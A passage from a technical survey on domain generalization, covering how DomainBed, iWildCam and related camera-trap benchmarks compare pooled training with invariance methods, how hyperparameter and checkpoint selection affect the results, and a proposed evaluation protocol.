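| Training environments | 67.0% | 67.2% (CORAL) | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave one out | 63.8% | 64.7% (MMD) | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test environment | 68.9% | 69.4% (MMD) | 58.5% | 70.2% |

Under each rule, no method beat pooled training's average by more than one point. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reported the same limit in the published 2021 version, which covered fourteen methods.

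This result applies to the methods and networks of the time, and it arose partly because earlier papers had used weak baselines. On Office-Home, the best published score had been 65.5%, and pooled training in DomainBed reached 67.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute the higher score to a larger network, stronger random image changes and careful tuning. They add that the other methods might also improve with the same techniques, so their result does not refute the earlier work.

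In the Colored MNIST columns, IRM beats pooled training by almost 12 points if both use the test environment to choose settings, but has no advantage if both use the training environments. Researchers who chose IRM's settings on test data and pooled training's settings on training data could report a gain of 18 points.

Leaving one environment out did worst in this study, but mostly because of Colored MNIST. DomainBed tests in turn on A, on B and on the original test environment, which reverses the colours. When the reversed environment is the test environment, a model trained on the pooled data relies on colour and scores about 10%. When A or B is the test environment, the training data combine the other with the reversed environment. Colour then agrees with the label on about half of the training images, so the best rule uses shape and scores 75%. The average of 75%, 75% and 10% is 53%,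 close to the measured 52.0%.

Suppose A is the test environment and we choose settings by leaving out B or the reversed environment. A network trained on B alone follows colour and scores 10% in the reversed environment. One trained on the reversed environment alone scores 20% on B. A network that has learned nothing scores 50%, so we would choose settings that prevent learning. The same happens when B is the test environment. Accuracies of 50% on A, 50% on B and 10% in the reversed environment would average 37%, and the measured average is 34.2%.

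Without Colored MNIST, pooled training averages 69.5% with settings chosen by validation on the training environments and 68.7% with settings chosen by leaving one environment out. The 2020 results are therefore weak evidence against leaving environments out when there are many and none reverses the pattern in the others.

Choosing settings using the test environment raised pooled training's accuracy by 6.5 points on Colored MNIST, 5.5 on the camera-trap benchmark and 1.4 on PACS. On the other four datasets, accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points, with a slight drop on Office-Home. A better selection rule would therefore have made a meaningful difference on only some datasets.

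### A stronger baseline and a larger test

Pooled training has also improved since 2020, and in 2025 Teterwak and colleagues presented a version called ERM++. Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, describe its ingredients as classifier warm-up, controlled fine-tuning and parameter averaging. Warm-up trains the new last layer first, so that its random starting weights don't disturb the pretrained layers. Parameter averaging uses the network's weights averaged over many training steps instead of its final weights. None of these ingredients requires environment labels. Zhu and colleagues quote Teterwak and colleagues as saying that ERM++ beat earlier versions of pooled training and all recent methods on DomainBed.

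ERM++ therefore raises the standard for a new method. If a method with an environment penalty also averages its weights, the pooled baseline needs weight averaging too. Otherwise the comparison doesn't show whether the penalty helped.

In a September 2026 study, Napoli and Borin tested ERM++ and eleven other alternatives to pooled training on recognising activities such as walking, running and climbing stairs from a phone's motion sensors. The environments are six datasets in one set of tests, and four positions of the phone on the body in the other, with the same people and type of device across positions. The study covers four network designs and more than 410,000 training runs.

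For each run, Napoli and Borin kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on held-out people from the training environments. They chose settings by the same accuracy, averaged over three random seeds. No alternative was significantly better than pooled training in either set of tests. Across datasets, ERM++ came closest, with an average gain of 0.8 points, and several others were significantly worse. Across all the settings tried, not just the chosen ones, 53% of ERM++ runs beat pooled training, compared with 46% for Fish, 40% for Group DRO and 34% for V-REx.

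Finding no significant difference does not prove that two methods are equal, and a study with three seeds and four phone positions could easily miss a gain of one point. But the result agrees with DomainBed's on a very different kind of data, and the study also tested methods designed for motion sensors.

Some combinations did better. Combining ERM++ with DDG, a change to the network that adapts its filters to each input, gave accuracy across datasets 2.9 points above plain pooled training. Across phone positions, these two combined with a form of pretraining gave a gain of 4.9 points. Both gains were statistically significant, but Napoli and Borin ranked the combinations by accuracy in the test environments. Their objectives, kinds of pretraining and network changes can be combined in 260 ways, so part of the winner's lead is probably luck. The comparison of single objectives avoids this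 problem because nobody picked a winner by its test score.

Their study also measured how much performance is lost by choosing checkpoints without test data. For the ten best pipelines that combined a different objective, pretraining and a network change, they compared the checkpoint chosen on training environments with the one that did best at test. Across datasets, the chosen checkpoint gained 2.3 points over pooled training and the best one gained 4.3. Across phone positions, the gains were 2.0 and 7.6 points. Choosing on training environments therefore captured 53% of the possible gain across datasets and 26% across phone positions. A practical rule could not capture all of the rest, because the best of 100 checkpoints does best partly by happening to suit that test environment.

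### When in-distribution accuracy is a usable guide

Validation on the training environments works well and takes little effort if models that do better there also do better in new environments. Makino and colleagues cite two studies that differ on whether this holds. Wenzel and colleagues (2022), in the study of 172 datasets mentioned earlier, found that accuracy in the training environments is often positively correlated with accuracy in new ones, while Teney and colleagues (2024) found a pronounced negative correlation on Camelyon17.

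Both patterns can arise in Colored MNIST, depending on how the models differ. Suppose every model recognises shapes perfectly but follows colour instead on a fraction $c$ of images, chosen at random. Its accuracies are

$$\text{pooled training environments: } 0.75 + 0.10c \qquad\qquad \text{test environment: } 0.75 - 0.65c$$

Each extra point of accuracy in the training environments comes with a loss of 6.5 points at test, so the correlation is perfectly negative and choosing by validation accuracy picks the worst model. If instead no model uses colour, but some recognise shapes better because they are larger or were trained for longer, both accuracies rise together and choosing by validation accuracy picks the best model.

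Models in a real collection differ both in overall quality and in which features they use. Better pretraining and larger networks usually improve accuracy everywhere, which may be why accuracy in the training environments and accuracy in new ones are often positively correlated. Changing the weight of an environment penalty mainly changes which features a model uses, so it can raise one accuracy while lowering the other. This happened with SCIL on Camelyon17, where choosing the weight by validation on the training hospitals would have set it to zero. A positive correlation across a varied collection of models therefore does not show that validation accuracy can be used to choose a penalty weight.

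In 2025, Salaudeen and colleagues argued that benchmarks where this correlation is strong and positive cannot test for reliance on spurious features. For example, if colour agreed with the label 78% of the time in the Colored MNIST test environment, instead of 10%, test accuracy would be $0.75 + 0.03c$. The model that always follows colour would score 85% in training and 78% at test, while the model that ignores colour would score 75% in both. The benchmark would rank the colour model first, although that model scores only 10% in the original test environment.

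An invariance penalty may score low on such a benchmark because it removed a feature that still helped, so a low score does not prove that the penalty failed. A model can also score high while relying on spurious features. If future environments will resemble the benchmark's test environment, however, the model that follows colour is the better choice.

The plot described for SCIL can show the direction of the correlation without test data. It should include different pooled models and models with different penalty weights, and it should use several held-out environments because a single one can be misleading. On Colored MNIST, environments A and B alone give a positive correlation, and the problem shows up only in the reversed environment.

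### Two rankings of the same methods

Even the ranking of two standard methods can depend on who ran them. Chen and Seghouane list published scores for PACS and also trained the same methods themselves. All four rows below use a ResNet-50.

| | Art | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, published | 84.7% | 80.8% | 97.2% | 79.3% | 85.5% |
| CORAL, published | 88.3% | 80.0% | 97.5% | 78.8% | 86.2% |
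| Pooled, 2026 rerun | 81.8% | 82.6% | 94.7% | 77.4% | 84.1% |
| CORAL, 2026 rerun | 80.0% | 82.7% | 93.4% | 75.7% | 82.9% |

CORAL is 0.7 points ahead in the published scores and 1.2 points behind in the rerun. We can't conclude much about CORAL from either difference. Its published lead comes entirely from the paintings, where it gains 3.6 points. On the other three styles it is slightly behind on average. In the rerun, the stated uncertainty in CORAL's average is 1.1 points, about as large as the gap.

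DomainBed's scores come from a random search over settings for each method, whereas Chen and Seghouane used the same values across methods for settings such as batch size and learning rate. Shared settings make the comparison simple, but they may happen to suit one method better than another.

Mixing rerun and published scores would be worse than using either set alone. Chen and Seghouane's method, CPCNet, scored 85.5%. That is 1.4 points above pooled training in their rerun, equal to the published score for pooled training, and 0.7 points below the published score for CORAL. They compare CPCNet with the rerun scores, which is fairer because all the methods were trained under one protocol. But they also searched over two design settings that only CPCNet has, so some of the 1.4 points may come from that search.

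Their rerun's results broadly match DomainBed's. Two of the twelve existing alternatives they ran with a ResNet-50 had a higher average than pooled training over four benchmarks, by 0.2 and 0.7 points.

### Search effort and random seeds

A longer search can make a method look better than another when there is no real difference between them. Suppose the test accuracies of a method's possible settings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the selection rule always picks the best setting tried. On average, the best of 3 settings is 0.8 points above the mean and the best of 20 is 1.9 points above it. If a team tries 20 settings of its own method and 3 of pooled training, its method will seem about one point better even if the two are identical. This is as large as the biggest gain DomainBed found in 2020.

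Giving each method the same number of trials makes the comparison fairer, but methods with more settings to tune are still at a disadvantage. If only one in ten random penalty weights works for IRM, a search with 20 trials has a 12% chance of missing all of them, a risk that pooled training avoids because it has no penalty weight. Running more trials for both methods reduces this problem, and plotting accuracy against the number of trials shows whether either method is still improving.

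Random starting weights and the order of the training data also change the result. Three runs are common in this literature, but they give a poor estimate of the average. If the runs have a standard deviation of $s$, a 95% confidence interval for the mean is about $\pm 2.5s$ with three runs, $\pm 1.2s$ with five and $\pm 0.7s$ with ten. In the results that Makino and colleagues compiled for Camelyon17, pooled training had a standard deviation of 4.9 points over ten runs. With three runs and the same standard deviation, the interval would be about $\pm 12$ points.

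One method may win simply because its random search drew better settings. Repeating only the last run, with the chosen settings fixed, doesn't show how much the result depends on that luck, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the search as well.

More seeds do not make up for having few test environments. They give a more precise estimate of how a method does on paintings, but don't show how it would do on a style outside the benchmark. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which Napoli and Borin used, checks whether paired differences between two methods tend to favour one of them. With four pairs, one for each PACS style, its smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.125, even if one method wins on all four. The test needs at least six pairs to get below 0.05. Counting each seed as a separate pair would give a smaller p-value, but the seeds for one style are not independent evidence about new styles.

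### Pretraining data that resemble the test environment

Pretraining data may include the test environment even when the training set does not. Networks used on PACS and Office-Home are usually pretrained on ImageNet, which consists mostly of photos. When photos are the test environment in PACS, the network trains on paintings, cartoons and sketches, but it starts from weights already fitted to many photos.

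DomainBed's scores for pooled training fit this explanation. On PACS, accuracy was 97.8% on photos, 88.1% on paintings, 79.1% on sketches and 78.0% on cartoons. On Office-Home, it was about 77% on both kinds of photo, 62.7% on art and 53.4% on clip art. Photos may also be easier to classify, and these figures cannot separate the two causes. Training the same network from random weights would help to separate them. Accuracy would be lower on every style, but if it were no longer higher on photos than on the others, pretraining probably caused the original gap.

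Newer networks make this harder to avoid because they learn from images across the web, including sketches and cartoons. Pooled training with the large CLIP network reached 98.6% on PACS, which leaves little room for improvement.

Giving both methods the same pretrained network removes most, but not all, of the unfairness from a comparison. A method that keeps the network close to its pretrained state, as DCCL does, benefits more if pretraining covered the test environment. Its advantage may disappear at a site that pretraining did not cover. For camera traps, if the pretraining data are public, one can search them for near-duplicates of the test photos. If they aren't, photos taken after the network's release are a safer test.

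### A protocol

The steps below assume 200 camera sites and a comparison between pooled training and one method that uses environment labels.

1. Choose the measure of success before training. It could be average accuracy per site, accuracy at the worst tenth of sites or macro F1, but it should match what the model is for.

2. Assign whole sites to each split, for example 140 for training, 30 for validation and 30 for the final test. Hold back some photos from the training sites to measure in-distribution accuracy. Keep bursts, and cameras that overlook the same clearing, in one split. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found a similar leak in the usual version of Rotated MNIST, which rotates the same 1,000 digits to make both training and test environments.

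3. Give pooled training everything that the other method has apart from the environment labels, including the pretrained network, image changes, weight averaging and number of training steps. If the other method draws equal numbers of photos from each site, add a pooled baseline that does so too. Training the method with shuffled environment labels, as described for contrastive losses, is a further check.

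4. Draw 20 random settings for each method from ranges fixed in advance, and choose between them by the measure from step 1 on the 30 validation sites. Include a penalty weight of zero, so that the search can reject the penalty. Choose the checkpoint on the same sites, not on the test sites.

5. Train the chosen settings with at least five new seeds, using the same seeds for both methods. With the search, this comes to 50 training runs. If that is affordable, repeat the search as well.

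6. Evaluate on the 30 test sites once, after all choices are final. If someone changes the method after seeing the results, those sites become validation data, and the next claim needs new test sites.

7. Average over seeds at each site, subtract one method's result from the other's, and calculate a confidence interval from the differences between sites. If these differences have a standard deviation of 5 points, 30 sites give an interval of about 1.9 points either way, which is too wide to confirm a gain of one point. It would take about 100 test sites to narrow it to one point.

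8. Report the selection rule, the search ranges and number of trials, the results for each site and seed, the in-distribution accuracy and the training time. A score obtained by choosing settings on the test sites can be useful as an estimate of what a better rule might achieve, but it needs a separate label, and the pooled baseline needs a score chosen the same way.

Three or four hospitals are too few for fixed splits. Each hospital can instead serve as the test environment in turn, with settings chosen by leaving out one of the remaining hospitals at a time. This requires many more runs. With four hospitals, 20 settings and two methods, the search alone takes 480 runs. The comparison still gives only four differences between the methods, one per hospital, so reporting all four is better than relying on their average.

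## Measuring gains on camera-trap images

Detecting a gain of one or two points takes dozens of test sites. Camera traps can supply them, because a single wildlife organisation may run hundreds of cameras. Since at least 2018, researchers have measured how much accuracy models lose at new cameras.

### The first measurements

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) used photos from twenty camera traps. It trained networks on photos from some cameras, then tested them on new photos from those cameras and on photos from the rest. Camera traps suit this design because the background hardly changes within a site and no photographer decides when to take the picture. The table gives the error rates.

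| Input | Known sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photo | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Photo cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

The mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so it explains little of the rise in error. Cropping removes most of the background, and it more than halved the error at new sites, to about the level for whole photos at known sites. Even with crops, the error at new sites was more than double the error at known sites. A crop still contains the lighting, the camera angle and some vegetation, so a network can keep using them. The animals at the new sites may also have been harder to recognise.

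*The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) made the task harder by testing in a different region, with some species that never appear in training. The paper describes the dataset as the first designed for that purpose. By contrast, the camera-trap benchmark in DomainBed uses only four of the Terra Incognita sites.

### iWildCam and its five splits

iWildCam, the camera-trap dataset in *WILDS*, is the largest of the standard tests. Koh and colleagues built it from 203,029 photos that Wildlife Conservation Society cameras took at 323 sites in several countries. It has 182 classes, including "empty". About a third of the photos are empty, 8% show ocellated turkeys, 3% ocelots and 2% grey foxes.

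| Split | Photos | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 129,809 | 243 |
| Validation, known sites | 7,314 | among the 243 |
| Test, known sites | 8,154 | among the 243 |
| Validation, new sites | 14,961 | 32 |
| Test, new sites | 42,791 | 48 |

Koh and colleagues assigned the sites to the splits at random. They then divided the photos from the 243 training sites by date, so the known-site test photos come from different days than the training photos. This keeps all the frames of a burst in one split. They also removed test photos of any class absent from training, so models tested on iWildCam never have to name an unfamiliar species, unlike in the 2019 challenge.

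### Why accuracy is not enough

The main measure on iWildCam is macro F1, because the rare species that accuracy barely registers are often the ones that most need monitoring. For one class, let TP be the number of its photos that the model labels correctly, FN the number it misses, and FP the number of other photos that it wrongly puts in the class. The F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP}+\text{FP}+\text{FN}}$$

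and macro F1 is the plain average over classes. Suppose a test set has 900 deer, 90 foxes and 10 ocelots. A model labels every deer correctly, but it labels 18 of the foxes as deer and all the ocelots as foxes.

| | TP | FP | FN | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 900 | 18 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Fox | 72 | 10 | 18 | 0.84 |
| Ocelot | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The model is right on 972 of the 1,000 photos, an accuracy of 97.2%. Its macro F1 is only 0.61, because it never finds an ocelot and ocelots count for a third of the score.

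This sensitivity to rare classes also makes macro F1 noisy. If the model recognised five of the ten ocelots, accuracy would rise by half a percentage point to 97.7%, but macro F1 would jump to 0.84. On iWildCam, a species with only a handful of test photos can also move the average, though by less, because each class counts for far less than a third of it.

### The 2021 baselines

Koh and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, on photos resized to 448 × 448 pixels. They chose settings on the 32 validation sites and ran each method with three random seeds.

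| Training | Macro F1, known sites | Macro F1, new sites | Accuracy, known sites | Accuracy, new sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 47.0% | 31.0% | 75.7% | 71.6% |
| CORAL | 43.5% | 32.8% | 73.7% | 73.3% |
| IRM | 22.4% | 15.1% | 59.9% | 59.8% |
| Group DRO | 37.5% | 23.9% | 71.6% | 72.7% |
| Pooled, classes weighted equally | 42.2% | 26.2% | 70.8% | 68.8% |

Pooled training loses 16 points of macro F1 at new sites but only 4 points of accuracy. The measure can also change which method ranks higher. At new sites, Group DRO has slightly higher accuracy than pooled training, but its macro F1 is 7 points lower.

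Koh and colleagues conclude that none of the other methods improved on pooled training. CORAL's average is 1.8 points higher than pooled training's at the test sites, but with three runs of each method, a 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −1.4 to 5.0 points. On the 32 validation sites, CORAL scored 37.0% and pooled training 37.4%, so someone choosing between them by validation score would have kept pooled training.

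The comparison was not entirely even, because Koh and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay for pooled training and reused those values for the other methods. They tuned only the penalty weights separately, trying three values for CORAL and four for IRM. CORAL, IRM and Group DRO also sampled every site equally often, so a site with one photo counted as much as a site with thousands. Pooled training did not balance the sites this way, so the differences in the table combine the effect of each method with the effect of balancing.

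CORAL also had little chance to compare sites. Each batch held 8 photos from each of two sites, so each of the 29,403 possible pairs of sites came up only about three times during training. Koh and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that IRM scored very low because of how their code estimates the penalty. The estimate can be biased when the code draws photos without replacement from small sites.

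### Are the new sites just harder?

A model might score lower at the 48 test sites because their photos are darker or their animals further away, and it would then score lower there even if it had trained on those sites. A direct way to check is to move some photos from the test environment into the training set and see whether the score on the rest goes up. Koh and colleagues did this with the tumour patches in Camelyon17. When they included one of the test hospital's ten slides in the training set, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so most of those patches were not inherently too hard to classify.

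They did not run this check on iWildCam. They argue instead that randomly assigning many sites should make the training and test sites about equally difficult, and that a 16-point gap is too large to be due to chance. They add that sites vary a lot and that somebody should measure the gap directly.

Their own results show how much scores depend on which sites are drawn. The pooled model's macro F1 was 37.4% on the 32 validation sites and 31.0% on the 48 test sites, although both sets are random draws of new sites. This is partly because they stopped training when the validation score was highest. The model's accuracy instead rose from 62.7% on the validation sites to 71.6% on the test sites, partly because the validation sites have fewer empty frames. Even at known sites, accuracy was 82.5% on the validation days and 75.7% on the test days. This 7-point difference is larger than the 4-point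 drop in accuracy from known to new sites, so accuracy alone is weak evidence that the model does worse at new sites.

*WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) provides an indirect check for the Terra Incognita photos. It tested models that had trained at none of these sites, including CLIP, a network that learned to match images with their captions. CLIP can choose a species from a list of names without training on camera-trap photos. It was right on 39.1% of the test photos from sites the 2018 study treated as known and 34.7% of those from its new sites. Two related models also did worse at the new sites, by 4.9 and 6.6 percentage points.

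Every site was equally new to these models, so the new sites seem somewhat harder. That could account for part of the 11-point rise in error that the 2018 study found on crops. The comparison is rough because Santamaria and colleagues first filtered the photos with an animal detector, and because a 5-point loss from 39% is not equivalent to a 5-point loss from 92%.

### How the species mix enters the gap

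Macro F1 can change between sites even if the model confuses species at the same rates. The model from the worked example, which labels a fifth of foxes as deer and every ocelot as a fox, could get a different score where foxes are common.

| Test set | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 900 deer, 90 foxes, 10 ocelots | 97.2% | 0.61 |
| 90 deer, 900 foxes, 10 ocelots | 81.0% | 0.46 |
| 90 deer, 900 foxes, no ocelots | 81.8% | 0.69 |

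In the second row, 180 foxes are now labeled as deer but there are only 90 deer, which halves the F1 score for deer. In the third row, the ocelots drop out of the average, and macro F1 rises to its highest value. The same happens on iWildCam, because the average covers only classes that occur in the split, and a rare species may occur in one split but not another.

A model also has a legitimate advantage at known sites, because the background there helps it guess which species a blurred photo shows. Removing background features from the model therefore cannot close the whole gap between known and new sites. It can only stop the model from applying one site's links between background and species to another site.

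To see how much of the gap in scores between known and new sites comes from the species mix, one can reweight the known-site test photos to match the mix at the new sites and recompute the scores. Any remaining gap comes from changes within species. The estimate is unreliable for species with only a few photos.

### Changes to the input and the data

Some of the simplest improvements leave the training method unchanged and need no site labels in training. Cropping images to the animal helped a lot in 2018, and the top entries in the 2020 iWildCam competition combined an animal detector with information from the whole burst of frames. One simple way to use the burst is to take the median of the predictions across its frames. Koh and colleagues left the detector out of their baselines because its training data are not public, and they mark leaderboard entries that use a detector.

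Pasting cut-out animals onto empty frames from other sites changes the training data instead. Suppose a forest site has 80 ocelots and 20 foxes, and an open site has 20 ocelots and 80 foxes. A model could identify the species correctly 80% of the time from the background alone. If we paste every animal onto one empty frame from each site, each background appears with 100 ocelots and 100 foxes, so it no longer helps predict the species.

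When sites lie on different continents, pasting at random can put animals in habitats where they don't live. iWildCam, for example, includes impalas from Africa and ocellated turkeys from Central America. Pasting an impala into a Central American forest teaches the model to ignore habitat, which is a reliable clue at every real site. Irena Gao and colleagues therefore pasted animals only onto backgrounds from cameras that had recorded the same species. They call such methods targeted augmentation, and in 2023 they reported a higher macro F1 at new iWildCam sites with the method than without it. The method uses site labels to choose the backgrounds but adds no penalty to the loss.

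Unlabelled photos are another plentiful resource. In 2021 the *WILDS* team released an extension, WILDS 2.0, with unlabelled data for several of its tasks, including photos from additional cameras for iWildCam. They tried a range of existing methods for using such data, with limited success. Looking up earlier photos from the same camera at prediction time seems more promising. Koh and colleagues cite work in which a detector keeps a memory bank for each camera and uses it to analyse new photos, which improved results considerably. This method requires a record of which camera took each photo, but not species labels for the stored photos.

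### Fine-tuned image-text models

Models like CLIP start from far more varied images than ImageNet contains, but they need further training to be useful here. Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, fine-tuned CLIP networks on iWildCam without using site labels in the loss. They wanted to keep what the network had learned before fine-tuning, so they created an altered copy $\tilde x$ of each photo $x$ with random image changes and minimised

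$$\mathcal L_{\text{classification}}+\lambda_1\,\big\|f(\tilde x)-f_0(\tilde x)\big\|^2+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(\tilde x)\big)$$

averaged over the photos. Here $f$ is the model in training and $f_0$ is the original CLIP model. The second term keeps the two models' outputs similar on altered photos. The third uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, to make predictions for the original and altered photos agree.

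The table gives macro F1. ViT-B/16 is a medium-sized vision transformer. CaRot, the strongest earlier method with that network, keeps the model close to a running average of its own weights.

| Training | ViT-B/16, known sites | ViT-B/16, new sites | ResNet-50, new sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, species names only | 8.8% | 11.0% | 6.2% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 32.8% | 22.3% | 15.4% |
| CaRot | 45.3% | 37.2% | 26.3% |
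| Yuan and colleagues' method | 51.7% | 39.3% | 29.1% |

The 39.3% is 17 points above plain fine-tuning, but that baseline is weak. With a CLIP ResNet-50, plain fine-tuning reached 15.4%, about half of what Koh and colleagues got from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The 2.1-point lead over CaRot better indicates what the new method adds, though Yuan and colleagues give no spread across seeds for these results. With the CLIP ResNet-50, another earlier method came within 0.1 points of the new one.

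The improvement also extends to known sites. Compared with plain fine-tuning, macro F1 rose by 19 points at known sites and 17 at new ones, so the gap between them grew slightly. The original CLIP model classifies only 15% of photos from new sites correctly, so staying close to it cannot help by supplying correct answers. The extra terms more likely act as general regularisation.

Some details of the experiment are unclear. Yuan and colleagues describe 201,399 training photos from 323 sites and 60,029 test photos from 91 other sites. But iWildCam has only 323 sites in total, and the two sets together contain more photos than the whole dataset. Their table also lists another method's results at known sites as a macro F1 of 59.8% and an average recall of 30.5%. A class with recall $r$ has an F1 score of at most $2r/(1+r)$, so an average recall of 30.5% allows a macro F1 of at most 46.7%. These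 problems make it risky to compare the 39.3% with results from other papers, though neither shows that it is wrong.

### Which gains used site labels

The next table compares this result with three methods that do use site labels, including LADDER, which applies classifiers from similar sites, and MESSI, which shares structure within groups of sites. The scores are macro F1 at new iWildCam sites.

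| Method | Plain or pooled training in the same study | With the method | Site labels in the training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, Koh and colleagues | 31.0% | 32.8% | Yes |
| LADDER, Jiang and colleagues | 11.2% | 11.6% | Yes |
| MESSI, Nguyen and colleagues | – | 33.2% | Yes |
| Fine-tuned CLIP, Yuan and colleagues | 22.3% | 39.3% | No |

The highest score comes from a method that doesn't use site labels. If the test photos are comparable, it beats the 2021 pooled baseline by 8 points. The methods that use site labels show at most small gains over a pooled baseline from the same study. However, none of these studies fine-tuned the same CLIP network with and without site labels, so the labels may still help when added to a strong pretrained network.

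### From one continent to another

Moving to another continent changes the species as well as the scenery. Santamaria and colleagues trained on 230,971 photos from the Serengeti in Tanzania and tested on Terra Incognita photos from the south-western United States. The training data have 46 classes and the test data 16, and the two lists differ. A classifier with a fixed set of outputs cannot do this task, so all the models compared match photos to text.

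Their method, WildIng, also uses text to describe what each photo shows. ChatGPT writes several short descriptions of each species, and a text encoder turns them into vectors, which WildIng averages. A vision-language model then describes the animal in the photo, and a small trainable network adjusts the vector of that description. The score for a species is

$$S = \alpha\,\cos(v,t)+(1-\alpha)\,\cos(l,t)$$

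where $v$ is the vector of the photo, $l$ that of its description and $t$ that of the species. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.5 in this experiment. The idea is that a phrase such as "long ears and a short tail" applies to an animal wherever it stands. Training uses no site labels.

Santamaria and colleagues report accuracy on the two Terra Incognita test sets, both new to every model here.

| Model | Training on Serengeti photos | Test set 1 | Test set 2 |
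|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 39.1% | 34.7% |
| Long-CLIP | None | 42.4% | 37.6% |
| CLIP with a small trained adapter | Yes | 27.5% | 16.2% |
| WildCLIP-LwF | Yes | 43.7% | 40.2% |
| WildIng | Yes | 50.1% | 40.0% |

Training on one continent can make a model worse on another. The CLIP adapter reached 84.8% on new Serengeti photos but fell to 16.2% on the second American test set, less than half of what CLIP scored there without further training. WildCLIP-LwF, which trains the image encoder while trying to preserve what it had already learned, avoided this.

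WildIng builds on Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP that accepts longer texts, and beats it by 7.7 and 2.4 points. Part of the 7.7-point gain needs no training on Serengeti photos. Long-CLIP alone scored 46.7% and 37.2% when names were set in phrases like "a photo captured by a camera trap", and WildIng beat those scores by 3.4 and 2.8 points. The standard deviations across 100 seeds were 2.4 and 1.9 points, so the averages can be trusted, but a single training run might show no gain.

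The choice of language model mattered much more. When Llama wrote the species descriptions instead of ChatGPT, accuracy fell from 50.1% to 28.8% on the first test set and from 40.0% to 21.3% on the second. Descriptions from two other language models gave similarly low scores. Text descriptions are therefore not automatically stable across continents, and anyone using the method needs to check them on labelled photos.

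*WildIng* also reports a 30% improvement over BioCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on images of plants, animals and fungi. BioCLIP scored only 21.1% and 14.5% in this test, far below its results elsewhere. *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* (2026) compared it with four small general-purpose vision-language models on 96 species, and BioCLIP beat all of them by at least 33 points. It still scored 18 points lower on camera-trap images than on clear photographs. The best general model lost 22 points, but the difference between the two losses could be due to chance. Specialist training data therefore improved performance but did not clearly reduce the loss from poor images.

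Within one region, models can do much better. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) describes a study in Gabon whose model reached 90% accuracy on 227 held-out camera stations, while a model trained in the United States scored 81.8% on Canadian photos of the same species. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) presents a model for African wildlife that reached 90.1% accuracy and a macro F1 of 0.902 on datasets not used in training. Its accuracy varied only from 89.4% to 91.3% across desert, savanna and woodland.

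That macro F1 is more than twice the best iWildCam figure above, but the two tests have different species and photos, so we can't use the scores to judge which model is better. The African study does report uncertainty well, because it calculates its confidence intervals by resampling whole camera sites instead of single photos. Resampling single photos would wrongly treat a hundred frames of one impala against one tree as a hundred independent tests.

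### Reading a claimed gain

A method that uses larger images or crops to the animal may beat a baseline simply because the animal covers more pixels in its input. A fox that is 100 pixels wide in a 2,048-pixel-wide photo shrinks to about 22 pixels when the photo is resized to a width of 448, and to about 11 at a width of 224.

The best network on other benchmarks may not be the best on camera traps. With pooled training, the small vision transformer that Nguyen and colleagues tested scored 5 points below a ResNet-50 on the camera-trap benchmark but 2 to 6 points above it on three benchmarks of ordinary images. A method and its baseline therefore need to use the same network.

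Whether the study trains the whole network can matter even more. Santamaria and colleagues also trained models on the Terra Incognita training sites. A linear classifier on frozen CLIP features scored 67.2% at the new sites, while WildCLIP, which uses the same type of network but trains the image encoder, scored 84.5%. But on the Serengeti data, the frozen features did better, at 84.8% compared with 68.7%, so neither choice is always a fair baseline.

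The validation split had a smaller effect in the 2021 experiments. Pooled training scored 31.0% at new sites when Koh and colleagues chose settings on other new sites, and 29.8% when they chose them on known sites. This 1.2-point difference is still two thirds of CORAL's apparent gain. The pooled result also had a standard deviation of 1.3 points across three seeds, so a gain of about that size from one run of each method is very weak evidence of an improvement.

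The quickest way to check a reported gain is often to look at the pooled baseline's score. In the LADDER experiments, the pooled model had a macro F1 of 11.2%, about a third of Koh and colleagues' 31.0% and close to the 11.0% that CLIP scored without training on any labelled camera-trap photos. Jiang and colleagues' smaller training set may partly explain the low score, and their comparison between methods may still be fair. But a gain over that baseline is weak evidence that the method would improve a well-trained model. Koh and colleagues have published their data splits, code and default settings, so anyone testing a new method on iWildCam can first check that their own pooled model reaches about 31%.
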